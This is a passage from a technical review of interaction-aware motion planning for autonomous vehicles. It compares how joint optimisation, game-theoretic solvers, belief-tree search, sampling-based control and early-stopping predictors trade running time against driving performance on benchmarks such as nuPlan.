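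Six agents allow 3⁶ = 729 lists, but most are impossible or pointless. IJP evaluates only the lists that occur when it combines its sampled ego trajectories with the predicted futures. It keeps the best-scoring combination for each list, and in the tests it optimised six of these combinations.

Finally, IJP follows the class with the lowest cost. It ignores the probability of the predicted future from which that class started, because Chen and colleagues found the predictor's probabilities unreliable. The planner can therefore choose a class that started from an unlikely future in which another driver makes room.

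### Running time and the 50-scene test

Chen and colleagues compared IJP with two other planners. One optimised only the ego vehicle's trajectory and treated every forecast as fixed. The other was a single-stage version of TPP, the tree planner described earlier, with ego-conditioned predictions. The predictor ran on an Nvidia 3090 graphics processor and the optimiser on a CPU. The first three columns of times are measurements, in seconds, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming six classes for both optimising planners.

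| Planner | Prediction | Building all problems | Solving one problem | Total, solved in parallel | Total, solved in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 0.051 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| Ego vehicle only | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| TPP, single stage | 0.690 | – | 0.006 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predicting once saves 0.64 seconds compared with TPP. IJP takes about half as long as TPP in total if it solves its six problems in parallel, but over 50 per cent longer if it solves them one after another. Chen and colleagues list parallel solving as a future improvement, so 0.35 seconds is an estimate of what IJP could achieve.

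Even that estimate may be too low. Each problem is a linear approximation around a first guess, and IJP repeats the approximation around each new solution for several rounds. The paper does not report the number of rounds or whether the times cover all of them. If they cover only one, each further round would add 0.3 seconds, even if the problems are solved in parallel.

The driving test used 50 scenes from the Boston part of nuPlan, including many with interactions and complicated road layouts. Each planner controlled the ego vehicle in closed-loop simulation. IJP scored 0.86 overall, compared with 0.71 for TPP and 0.62 for the planner that optimised only the ego vehicle. Their scores for avoiding collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault were 0.95, 0.89 and 0.66 respectively.

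The ego-only planner's low score is surprising because it treated the forecasts most cautiously. Chen and colleagues suspect that when several agents were close by, poor forecasts left it no feasible path, and it then overreacted. IJP can still find a path in such cases by moving the agents off their forecasts. Part of IJP's advantage may come from tolerating bad predictions, which would help even if no driver reacted to the ego vehicle. The test is small and cannot separate this effect from the benefit of calculating reactions correctly.

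### Giving each driver a separate objective

IJP minimises one objective for everyone. Game-theoretic methods instead give each driver a separate objective and compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans where no driver can do better by changing only their own plan.

In the merge that needs 4 metres of room, suppose each driver's cost is the square of their own displacement plus the square of the room still missing. If the ego vehicle moves by x and the other driver by y, their costs are x² + (4 − x − y)² and y² + (4 − x − y)² respectively. The ego vehicle's best response to a given y is x = (4 − y)/2, and the other driver's best response to a given x is y = (4 − x)/2.

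Iterative best response finds the equilibrium by letting the drivers take turns. If the other driver starts at y = 0, the ego vehicle responds with x = 2. The other driver then responds with y = 1, the ego vehicle changes to x = 1.5, and both values approach 1.33 metres as the rounds continue. Each response makes the previous one out of date, so a learned predictor that supplied the responses would have to run again in every round. The rounds have to run in sequence, so five of them would take 0.86 seconds with the 172-millisecond forecasts of INTERACT.

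Stronger penalties slow convergence. In the example, each round removes 75 per cent of the remaining error, but only 19 per cent if the penalty for missing room is nine times as large. Planners need strong collision penalties in tight traffic, where reactions matter most, so the method may be slowest there.

The equilibrium also differs from the best joint solution. Minimising the sum of the two costs would make each driver provide 1.6 metres and leave 0.8 metres missing instead of 1.33, because the joint objective counts the benefit to both drivers. If the full 4 metres are required, every way of dividing them is an equilibrium, since neither driver can provide less without causing a collision. Game theory alone would therefore not determine which driver gives way, but IJP's weights select one of these divisions.

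### Re-weighting fixed trajectories in BIBeR

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), a planner that goes through the rounds without new predictions. A learned predictor, LAformer, first gives five possible trajectories for each agent, with probabilities, and a rule-based generator supplies 128 for the ego vehicle. These trajectories stay fixed, and BIBeR only updates their weights in each round.

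If w is the weight of trajectory l of road user i, the update is

w_{i,l} ← w_{i,l} exp(cᵢ R_{i,l}).

The reward R_{i,l} is lower if the trajectory collides with or comes too close to other road users' trajectories that currently have high weights. The number cᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much the planner relies on the game to describe driver i. The probability of a trajectory is its original probability multiplied by its weight.

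Suppose the predictor gives the driver behind a gap a 70 per cent chance of keeping speed and a 30 per cent chance of slowing down. The ego vehicle strongly favours merging, so keeping speed has a reward of −1.5 and slowing down has a reward of 0. With full confidence, the chance of slowing down rises to 66 per cent after one round and 90 per cent after two. With a confidence of 0.2, it rises to only 37 per cent after one round.

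Only the ego vehicle's reward includes progress and comfort. The other drivers' rewards depend only on keeping clear of everyone else, so braking does not lower their rewards, and only the original forecast limits how much they yield. After ten rounds with the same rewards and full confidence, the forecast would have almost no influence.

The order of the updates also affects how well the planner drives. BIBeR updates the ego vehicle first, so the other road users tend to adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues updated the ego vehicle last, the planner behaved more like one that predicts first and plans afterwards, and it drove significantly worse.

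BIBeR's trajectories are fixed, so it can check all pairs of them for collisions before the first round. With ten agents, there are 128 × 50 = 6,400 pairs involving the ego vehicle and 1,125 between agents. The reported running time was 172 milliseconds before the first round and 257 after ten, or less than 9 milliseconds per round. Distelzweig and colleagues left the predictor and the trajectory generator out of their runtime analysis, so the full running time is probably longer. Two rounds gave about the same driving performance as ten. The planner converged after 1.3 rounds on average when the ego vehicle was standing in traffic, and after 2.2 in left turns.

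BIBeR gains this speed by re-weighting trajectories that the predictor has already proposed, so it cannot calculate any other reaction. If none of a driver's five trajectories slows down enough to open a gap, re-weighting cannot produce one that does. Replacing LAformer with a joint predictor made the driving worse on all four benchmarks tested. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to joint forecasts already determining who yields to whom.

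### When a game becomes a single optimisation

In a potential game, the planner can find an equilibrium by minimising one function, without taking turns. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, use costs of the form

Vᵢ = α Vᵢ^self(uᵢ) + β Σ_{j≠i} Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ), with Vᵢⱼ = Vⱼᵢ.

The first term covers a driver's own aims, such as keeping to a desired speed, and the second penalises closeness to each other vehicle. The corresponding potential function adds up everyone's own terms and counts each pair once:

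Φ = α Σᵢ Vᵢ^self(uᵢ) + β Σ_{i<j} Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ).

If one driver changes plan, Φ changes by exactly as much as that driver's cost, so at a minimum of Φ no driver can lower their cost by changing only their own plan. In the merge example, Φ = x² + y² + (4 − x − y)², which is smallest at the same 1.33 metres each.

Liu and Liu simulated five vehicles crossing a junction. Optimising each vehicle's plan in turn took about 2.5 rounds per time step on average, or roughly 13 single-vehicle problems, whereas using the potential function meant solving one larger problem. They also saved time by starting from the previous solution and improving it only two or three times per step. This worked well while the vehicles were far apart. In the middle of the junction, where the situation changed quickly, the errors grew by orders of magnitude and optimising in turn took more rounds.

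The simplification requires that closeness bothers both drivers equally. A driver in a hurry who accepts smaller gaps than others would break this symmetry. Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, allow some asymmetry. Their solver improves all the plans together, and each improvement Δ has to satisfy

(S + A) Δ = −r,

where r measures how far the plans are from equilibrium. The matrix S contains the symmetric part of the interactions, as in a potential game, and A the part where interests conflict. Symmetric matrices are easier to handle, so the solver prepares S once and then repeatedly solves SΔ_new = −r − AΔ_old. The closer the game is to a potential game, the fewer repetitions this takes.

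In simulated merges with six cars, the conflicting part was tiny. Each repetition reduced the error by a factor of more than 20 million on average, even though the cars had an incentive to stay ahead of each other. But this result depends on the cost functions that Zhang and colleagues wrote, and real drivers may be more competitive.

### How solving time grows with the number of players

A game solver puts all the players' plans into one system of equations and solves such a system many times. If the system is dense, doubling the number of unknowns takes about eight times as many operations. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports computing times of 0.4 seconds for one vehicle, 1.9 for two, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four, with unoptimised code on a single processor thread.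 This is fast enough to simulate most interactions faster than real time, but far too slow for a planner.

Other solvers are much faster. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on eight miniature race cars and computed 20-step plans for all of them in less than 200 milliseconds. All eight cars followed the computed plans, so the experiment tested the solver's speed but not its ability to predict independent drivers. The solver in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) took 3 milliseconds for a three-car merge with a horizon of 10 steps and 39 milliseconds with 30 steps. The older solvers it was compared with took at least 400 milliseconds for 30 steps. Much of the speedup comes from replacing strict constraints with penalties, which leaves fewer unknowns.

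These times apply when the planner knows what each driver wants. Schweppe and Schmuck handle uncertain intentions by including a copy of the game for each combination of intentions. Four drivers with three possible intentions each would require 81 copies.

A fast solver may also find the wrong equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues note that a game can have several equilibria, with different passing orders, and that the starting guess influences which one the solver reaches. If the ego vehicle computes an equilibrium where the other driver yields, while the other driver expects the ego vehicle to yield, both will go. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) avoid the dependence on a starting guess by searching through possible actions, with a guarantee of correctness, but their method takes seconds.

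### Cheaper models of the response

A predictor can also output a formula for the agents' reactions. Ivanovic, Elhafsi and colleagues (2020), in *MATS*, train a network to forecast the scene as a mixture of linear systems, one for each mode. In simplified notation, each has the form

s_{t+1} = A_t s_t + B_t u_t + c_t,

where s_t is the state of the scene and u_t the ego vehicle's control. The network supplies the matrices A_t and B_t and the vector c_t for every step. It runs once, and the planner can then calculate the response to any plan by matrix multiplication. With ten agents and four numbers per agent, multiplying by A_t takes 1,600 multiplications per step, or 64,000 for a 40-step plan. Wang and colleagues point out that this form also suits standard control methods, which work with equations of motion rather than lists of future positions.

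Within a mode, however, reactions are proportional to changes in the plan. If moving over by 10 centimetres slows the car behind by 0.1 m/s, moving over by 20 centimetres must slow it by 0.2 m/s. A single linear system therefore cannot represent a driver who ignores the ego vehicle up to a point and then yields. Chen and colleagues argue that the simplicity of linear systems limits how well this approach performs.

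Branch model predictive control, the method used by the junction planner described at the start, can represent such a choice. It lists a few possible responses by the other driver, such as braking or keeping speed, and optimises a tree of ego trajectories with one branch for each response. As in MARC, the branches share their first segment. The planner optimises only the ego vehicle's motion, so it does not need to find an equilibrium. But it can consider only the listed responses, and the tree grows quickly. With three responses at each of two decision points, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 segments, and each additional driver who responds separately triples the number of branches at each decision point.

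### Do calculated reactions match real ones?

Joint optimisation and games both calculate what drivers would do if they minimised a given cost function, but real drivers may act differently. In their paper on INTERACT, Distelzweig and colleagues object that joint methods assume all vehicles share one driving objective, which leads to a single solution for the whole scene.

Chen and colleagues accept that the reactions IJP calculates lack statistical grounding, since nothing in the training makes them match how people respond. They explain that the necessary data hardly exist, because a recording shows how a driver responded to what the ego vehicle did, but not how they would have responded had it acted differently. They defend IJP on the grounds that it drove much better than the other planners in simulation. That result supports IJP's choice of plans, but is only indirect evidence that it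 predicts reactions correctly. Chen and colleagues also propose training the predictor and the optimiser together, so that recorded behaviour could shape the calculated reactions.

BIBeR addresses this with the confidence cᵢ. At each planning step, it compares a driver's actual motion with two earlier forecasts, one from the game and one from the predictor alone. If the predictor's forecast was closer, cᵢ falls and the planner relies more on the predictor. In tests with learned traffic agents, this improved time-to-collision compliance, especially in lane changes, and had no consistent effect on the other measures. But the check works only after the two forecasts have diverged. Before the ego vehicle starts to merge, a driver who will yield may move in the same way as one who won't.

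Khakpour and colleagues tested the assumption on recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. They fitted ten parameters for each driver, such as desired speed and the importance of avoiding conflicts. They then predicted the movements of vehicles left out of the fitting, using only each vehicle's starting state, its route and average parameters for similar drivers. Besides the game, they tested a cooperative version, where the drivers minimise their total cost, and an independent version, where each driver responds to fixed forecasts of the others. The table gives the average position errors, and the median computing times from a separate set of 42 scenes.

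| Version | Error, vehicles with others nearby | Error, vehicles without | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.62 m | 7.16 m | 2.1 s |
| Cooperative | 8.04 m | 7.31 m | 1.4 s |
| Independent | 8.09 m | 7.23 m | 1.4 s |

The game predicted interacting vehicles best but had almost no advantage for other vehicles, which suggests that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims. However, its error was only about 6 per cent lower than when drivers were modelled as independent, and it took 50 per cent longer to compute. Most of the remaining error was in timing, partly because the recordings did not include the traffic lights.

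The recordings also contained too few close encounters to show how strongly drivers avoid conflicts. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 much tighter encounters with typical fitted parameters, 43 per cent ended in a collision. They then chose the weights for avoiding conflicts and for smooth steering to meet safety and comfort targets, which reduced the share to 12 per cent. Adding a stiffer penalty near contact removed the remaining collisions. The new weights also made predictions of ordinary traffic slightly more accurate. But a planner that used them in a tight merge would rely on other drivers being as careful as the weights assume, in situations closer than any in the data.

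## Sampling, search depth and parallel hardware

The methods described so far save time by reusing forecasts, fixing some agents' motion or calculating reactions from an assumed cost function. A planner that lets every agent react in every rollout can still limit the number and length of its rollouts and run many of them at once.

### Searching a sample of scenarios

A planner that doesn't know other road users' intentions can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible intention, and update it as they move. To choose an action, it can search a belief tree, which branches for every action the ego vehicle could take and for every observation that could follow, because each observation leads to a different belief. With |A| actions, |Z| possible observations and a depth of H steps, the last level has |A|^H × |Z|^H nodes. Three actions, 100 observations and five steps give about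 2.4 trillion nodes.

*DESPOT* (2016) presents a solver that searches only a small part of this tree. It first samples a set of scenarios, each of which fixes the agents' intentions and the random numbers for all later steps. The agents can still react to the ego vehicle, because their motion also depends on its actions. The tree contains only observations that occur in at least one scenario. According to *Social Navigation Planning Based on People's Awareness of Robots* (2018), the number of nodes is on the order of |A|^H times the number of scenarios. With 500 scenarios, the example has about 121,500 nodes on the last level.

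The ego vehicle's actions still make the tree grow exponentially with the number of steps. Building all of it takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 simulated steps per scenario, or 3.6 million agent-steps for 500 scenarios and 20 agents. If the agents' futures were fixed, as in Vec-QMDP, 50,000 agent-steps would be enough. In practice, DESPOT estimates each branch's value and explores only the promising branches.

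A small sample can also mislead the search. If observations split the scenarios ten ways at every step, 500 scenarios leave 50 in each branch after one step, five after two and, on average, fewer than one after three. A branch with only one scenario has only one possible future, so the planner chooses actions there as if everyone's intentions were known. DESPOT counteracts this with regularisation, a penalty on the size of the policy, so it includes an extra branch only if the branch improves the result by more than the penalty. The resulting policy is provably close to optimal, provided that some small policy is. In tests on problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states, DESPOT matched and sometimes outperformed POMCP, another solver based on sampling.

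### Pedestrians who react

Luo and colleagues combined a parallel version of DESPOT with PORCA, their pedestrian model, to drive a vehicle through crowds. For each scenario, the solver draws every pedestrian's intention from the belief. The intention is either to walk to a particular place or to stand still.

At each step, PORCA gives each walking pedestrian a preferred velocity of 1.2 m/s towards their goal. For every pair of road users, it works out which relative velocities would cause a collision within a set time. If the pair are on course to collide, it finds the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents this and divides the change between them. Each pedestrian then stays as close to the preferred velocity as the resulting constraints allow. Finally, the program moves everyone and adds a little random noise.

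Two pedestrians share equally the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. A vehicle cannot step sideways, so a pedestrian within 1.5 metres of it takes a larger share, rising from 50 per cent at that distance to 95 per cent at contact. If the required change is 0.4 m/s, a pedestrian 2 metres from the vehicle contributes 0.2 m/s and one 0.75 metres away contributes 0.29 m/s.

The search runs this model so often that each step has to be quick. Luo and colleagues considered letting pedestrians look several steps ahead, which would keep them from getting stuck when someone blocks their way. They decided this would take too long and instead added the patience rule described earlier. They also kept the number of actions low by having a separate program plan the vehicle's path, so the search only chooses whether to accelerate, brake or keep the same speed.

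The system replanned three times a second on a laptop with a small graphics processor and drove a robot scooter across a busy campus plaza. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the scooter moved 33 centimetres between plans. A car at 15 m/s would move 5 metres in the same time.

In a simulation with 150 pedestrians, the vehicle took 74 seconds on average to reach its goal. It took 105 seconds when the same search used a model in which pedestrians walked straight towards their goals whatever the vehicle did. Neither version had a collision in the runs that reached the goal. But the simulated pedestrians also followed PORCA, so the planner had an almost perfect model of them. Luo and colleagues also tested the model on 46 recorded pedestrian trajectories, giving it each person's true goal. PORCA predicted 80 per cent of them to within 0.4 metres on average over three seconds, compared with 67 per cent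 for the straight-line model.

### Learning which behaviours to sample

Randomly sampled scenarios can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. If a driver has a 1 per cent chance of cutting in recklessly, a set of 50 scenarios drawn from the belief will include no reckless cut-in about 61 per cent of the time.

Importance sampling draws rare events more often than they would occur and gives them less weight to compensate. If a reckless manoeuvre has a 1 per cent probability but the planner draws it 20 per cent of the time, about ten of 50 scenarios will contain it. Each of those gets a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.80 ≈ 1.24, so the estimated value of a plan is still right on average.

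An earlier version of DESPOT needed human experts to specify which events to sample more often. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to do this for the 20 road users nearest the ego vehicle. The network takes the current belief and observation and outputs a sampling probability for each route that each road user might follow.

Training is a game between the network and the planner. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected value under the sampled scenarios, and the network learns sampling probabilities that make this value as low as possible. This directs samples towards the routes that threaten the ego vehicle most. In one scene, a car beside the ego vehicle was more likely to move right, away from it, but the network gave more samples to a move left into the ego vehicle's path, so the planner slowed down.

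In 400 simulated runs, LEADER travelled 13 per cent further than a DESPOT planner that sampled all routes equally, and had a collision rate of 0.007 compared with 0.014. The paper defines this rate as collisions per 1,000 time steps of a third of a second. The average run covered little more than 100 metres, so at walking pace or faster, all 400 runs would contain only about one collision for each planner. Unless the stated unit is wrong, that is too few to show which planner is safer.

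Learning the sampling probabilities adds little computation during driving, because the planner only runs one extra network. Most of the added computation happens beforehand, in training. LEADER needed 19 hours of training, with 12 planners running at once, to overtake the best planner with hand-designed sampling.

### Parallel rollouts

Since agents' moves within a time step don't depend on each other, a graphics processor can update every agent in every rollout at once. With 30 plans, 64 scenarios and 20 agents, each step has 38,400 independent updates, enough to occupy thousands of arithmetic units.

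Hand-written driving rules do not use graphics processors efficiently. A graphics processor runs threads in groups, of 32 on Nvidia hardware, and is fastest when all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction on different data. If the agents in a group need different rules, the processor runs the rules one after another, and the threads that don't need the current rule wait.

Suppose a group of 32 threads handles 32 agents, one per thread. Twenty are following another car, which takes one unit of time to compute, eight are considering a lane change, which takes six, and four are waiting at a junction, which takes two. The group computes the three cases one after another, so it takes 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 units of time, during which its 32 threads could do 288 units of work. The calculations require only 20 + 48 + 8 = 76, so about three quarters of the capacity goes unused. Sorting agents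 by rule before each step would reduce this waste, but the sorting also takes time. Neural networks largely avoid the problem because they perform the same operations whatever an agent is doing, but they perform far more operations.

In *HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018), several CPU cores follow different paths through the belief tree at the same time, while a graphics processor runs the simulations at the ends of those paths. In simulated robot tasks, this made planning up to several hundred times faster than with the original DESPOT.

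Parallel hardware can make a planner 300 times as fast only if the work that must still run serially took less than a three-hundredth of the original time. Even this speed-up adds little depth to a full search. With three actions to choose from at each step, each further level of the tree triples the work, so the faster planner can search about five more levels in the same time. If each level covers a third of a second, that extends the horizon by less than two seconds.

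### Sampling the ego vehicle's controls

The planners above choose among three actions at each step. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead varies acceleration and steering continuously. It starts from the previous plan, adds random changes to make many new control sequences, and simulates each one. If Sᵢ is the cost of sequence i and S_min the lowest cost, each sequence gets a weight proportional to

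exp(−(Sᵢ − S_min)/β).

The new plan is the weighted average of all the sequences. With β = 1, costs of 10, 11 and 15 give weights of 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent. Averaging can produce a bad plan when two good ones are very different. If one merges ahead of a car and the other behind it, their average could hit the car.

*IANN-MPPI* (2025) applies the method to merging and notes that the simulations run well in parallel, so a controller can test thousands of samples in real time. This is much harder if a neural network has to predict the agents' reactions to each sample.

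*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines MPPI with a smaller version of SMART, the token-based traffic model. For each ego trajectory, SMART generates several random futures for the other agents. A thousand control sequences with ten futures each would take 10,000 rollouts. To avoid this, the planner clusters similar sequences and runs SMART for only one representative of each cluster, so 20 clusters would need 200 rollouts. Like INTERACT, this method assumes that agents react in nearly the same way to similar plans, and it can fail near the same give-way thresholds.

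Mustafa and colleagues report neither the number of samples nor the running time, so their paper doesn't show whether the planner is fast enough for real traffic.

The planner's weighting of the futures is also questionable. It gives more weight to futures to which SMART assigns a higher probability, although the random draws already produce those futures more often. If SMART gives a driver a 70 per cent chance of yielding, the driver will yield in about seven of ten draws. Weighting those seven by 0.7 and the other three by 0.3 raises the planner's estimate of that chance to 84 per cent.

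Mustafa and colleagues tested the planner in the nuPlan simulator against other drivers who varied in their willingness to yield. They compared it with four versions that used the same predictor and controller but handled the forecasts differently.

| Forecasts | Lane merges completed | Collisions, slip-road merge | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
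| Not conditioned on the ego plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Conditioned only on the previous plan | 56% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Conditioned, one future per agent | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Conditioned, probabilities fixed over time | 56% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

Conditioning only on the previous plan saves the most computation among the conditioned versions, because all the new samples share one set of forecasts. It also caused the most collisions on the slip road. Predicting only one future per agent also saves computation, but it led to collisions when the planner wrongly predicted that a driver would yield. Both versions crashed more often on the slip road than the planner without conditioning, so conditioning simplified in these ways can be less safe than no conditioning.

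The samples are small. The paper reports 20 runs per scenario, so a single run accounts for 5 per cent, but the merge percentages are consistent with 16 runs rather than 20.

### Stopping a rollout early

A planner can also save time by simulating less of the future when simulating further would not change its plan. *RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a planner that works from camera images. One network encodes the images and predicts how the encoded scene will change, in one-second steps, for up to four seconds. A second network uses the result to generate six trajectories and picks one.

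After each predicted second, RISE estimates how much the plan would improve if the prediction continued. To train it, Lu and colleagues ran the planner with every possible number of steps on recorded scenes and scored the resulting plans. If q_h is the score after h steps, RISE learns to continue when

max over j > h of [(q_j − q_h) − λ(j − h)] > 0,

where λ is the cost of a step, normally 0.005. Suppose the score is 0.900 now, 0.902 after one more step and 0.915 after two. One further step gains only 0.002, which is less than it costs, but two gain 0.015 for a cost of 0.010, so the prediction continues.

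Lu and colleagues compared RISE with two simpler rules on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving.

| When the prediction stops | Average number of steps | Time | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a random depth | 2.03 | 264 ms | 89.5 |
| When the encoded scene stops changing much | 2.98 | 309 ms | 89.7 |
| When further steps should not improve the plan (RISE) | 2.40 | 287 ms | 90.8 |

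RISE used 40 per cent fewer steps than the maximum of four. The paper gives no time for all four steps, but based on the times for the two simpler rules, each step appears to take about 47 milliseconds, so a full prediction would take roughly 356 milliseconds. By that estimate, RISE saves about 70 milliseconds, or a fifth of the total. Time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of steps because encoding the images and generating trajectories take the same time however many steps RISE uses.

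Stopping early can also improve the plan. In 1,248 scenes, mostly with open roads and little interaction, the planner did best with no prediction, and using all four prediction steps lowered its average score from 89.9 to 88.4. Another 2,180 scenes, often with crossing vehicles or dense groups of pedestrians, needed all four steps, and going from none to four raised the score from 88.5 to 91.1.

Stopping early therefore saves the least computation in the scenes where reactions matter most. A vehicle that replans at fixed intervals must still allow time for all four steps, although stopping early in other scenes saves energy and frees the processor for other work.

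RISE also predicts only one future per scene, based on the ego vehicle's past motion, rather than one for each candidate plan. A planner could apply the same stopping rule to each plan's rollout. If all the rollouts ran in parallel, each one that stopped early would reduce total computation, but the planner would still have to wait for the longest one to finish.

### How much batching saves

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of processing candidates together. Its tasks include simulated robots whose joints have separate controllers, battles in the video game StarCraft, and simple games with moving particles, but not road traffic. Unlike a driving planner, its planner controls all the agents. One network proposes sequences of actions for all the agents, and another simulates up to eight steps of each sequence and scores the outcome.

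The table gives average times on an Nvidia RTX 3090. The program generated the candidates one by one but simulated and scored them together.

| Candidates | Generating one by one | Simulating and scoring together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 ms | 10.1 ms | 66.0 ms |
| 2 | 106.3 ms | 12.8 ms | 119.1 ms |
| 4 | 209.0 ms | 13.3 ms | 222.3 ms |
| 8 | 414.6 ms | 13.4 ms | 428.0 ms |
| 16 | 827.9 ms | 13.3 ms | 841.2 ms |

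Generation time doubled when the number of candidates doubled, but simulating and scoring 16 candidates took only 3 milliseconds longer than simulating and scoring one. Zou and colleagues then generated eight candidates in a single batch, which made generation 4.2 to 6.0 times faster across six tasks and two graphics processors. On the RTX 3090, this would reduce the total time for eight candidates from 428 to about 85 milliseconds.

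Running times stay this flat only while the hardware has spare capacity. The timed tasks had two to four agents. BeTop's network, which forecasts road traffic, took nearly twice as long for 32 agents as for eight. To keep times flat, the rest of the planner also has to work in batches. Yu and colleagues attribute the growth in HYPE's running time mainly to repeating the cost calculation for each proposal.

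Longer simulations were also less reliable. Zou and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of outcomes, where 1 means perfect agreement. It fell from 0.81 after eight steps to 0.65 after 16, so they limited the planner to eight.

### Limits of parallel hardware

As with SMART and INTERACT, adding processors doesn't reduce the number of prediction steps that have to run in sequence. MPPI and tree search also have to wait for one set of rollouts to finish if they use its results to choose the next.

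Memory use grows with the product of the number of plans, agents and futures per plan. Suppose a predictor stores 3 kilobytes for each agent at each step. For 20 agents and eight steps, the 200 rollouts in the clustered MPPI example would need about 96 megabytes, while all 10,000 would need 4.8 gigabytes. Processing the rollouts in smaller groups reduces peak memory, but the groups must run one after another.

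The vehicle also has to power the processor and remove its heat. The RTX 3090 is rated at 350 watts. An electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres draws 4.5 kilowatts on average at 30 km/h, so running this processor at full power would add about 8 per cent to the car's power use. In a traffic jam at 10 km/h, with the same consumption per kilometre, it would add 23 per cent.

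## Whether reactive prediction improves driving enough to justify its cost

Reactive forecasts are worth their time, memory and power only if they improve the vehicle's driving. Most of the evidence comes from nuPlan, which turns recorded drives into short simulations. The planner controls the ego vehicle, while the other vehicles either repeat their recorded motion (non-reactive traffic) or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (reactive traffic). Pedestrians repeat their recorded motion in both cases, as Distelzweig and colleagues note in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*.

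nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort. A major failure, such as a serious collision or leaving the road, reduces the score for that scene to zero. One failure therefore costs up to 3.3 points in a set of 30 scenes, but less than 0.1 in a set of 1,118.

| Test set | Scenes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 1,118 | 14 common types of scene, mostly with little interaction |
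| Test14-random | 261 | a random selection from the same 14 types |
| Test14-hard | about 270 | the scenes of each type on which PDM-Closed scored lowest |
| Dynamic-10 | 200 | ten types of scene with moving traffic |
| interPlan | 80 | altered scenes with parked cars, jaywalkers and dense traffic |
| interPlan-LC | 30 | lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic |

### Removing the ego plan from the forecast

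The most direct test is to change only a planner's forecasts. Distelzweig and colleagues did this with INTERACT, which forecasts how other road users would respond to each of five representative plans.

| Forecast used by INTERACT | Test14-hard | interPlan-LC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, conditioned on the ego plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Learned, not conditioned | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 |

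On Test14-hard, removing the ego plan raised the score by 0.14 points, less than half the points lost when a single scene fails. Both learned forecasts beat constant velocity by more than a point. In these scenes, predicting traffic accurately helped, but predicting how it would respond to the ego vehicle did not.

On the 30 lane changes, removing the ego plan from the learned forecast lowered the score by 4.36 points. The vehicle caused no collisions and stayed on the road with or without the plan, and most of the loss came from progress along the route, which fell by 6.1 points. Conditioning on the ego plan therefore got the vehicle further without making it measurably safer. Without the plan, the learned forecast did no better than a constant-velocity forecast.

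Constant velocity would also save nearly all of the 172 milliseconds that INTERACT spends on prediction for each plan, reducing the total from 236 milliseconds to about 64. But the planner would score 1.2 points lower on the difficult scenes and 3.8 points lower on the lane changes.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with DTPP, the tree planner that adds each plan to the predictor as a query. They tested three versions on Dynamic-10.

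| Version of DTPP | Reactive traffic | Non-reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Conditioned, early fusion | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Conditioned, plan as query | 89.8 | 89.6 |

Conditioning with a query added 5.7 points in reactive traffic and took only 7.4 extra milliseconds. But it added just as many points in non-reactive traffic, where no car can respond to the ego vehicle, so better anticipation of reactions cannot explain most of the gain.

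DTPP trains its predictor and cost function together, so conditioning may help by giving the cost function more useful information about each plan. Hindsight may also help, since a plan that resembles the recorded driver's path contains clues about how the other cars will move. The early-fusion version also uses the ego plan but gained less than half as much, so the network's design matters as well as the conditioning.

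*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* tested its planner, TPP, in more interactive traffic, using 100 scenes from nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. A learned driving policy controlled the other cars, and the simulator added cars around the ego vehicle to provoke interactions. The table gives the percentage of time steps the ego vehicle spent in collision or off the road, and a measure of how much area it covered.

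| Predictor | Ego plan included | In collision | Off the road | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterised model | Yes | 0.46% | 0.60% | 164 |
| Rasterised model | No | 0.53% | 1.05% | 163 |
| PredictionNet | Yes | 1.00% | 0.10% | 174 |
| PredictionNet | No | 0.63% | 0.71% | 151 |
| AgentFormer | Yes | 0.97% | 0.20% | 174 |
| AgentFormer | No | 1.30% | 0.53% | 163 |

Conditioning improved eight of the nine results. The exception is PredictionNet's collision figure, which rose by more than half while the vehicle covered 15 per cent more area. This would be expected if a planner relied on other drivers to make room and they sometimes didn't. But with only 100 scenes, a few long collisions could also explain it.

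### Constant velocity with better proposals

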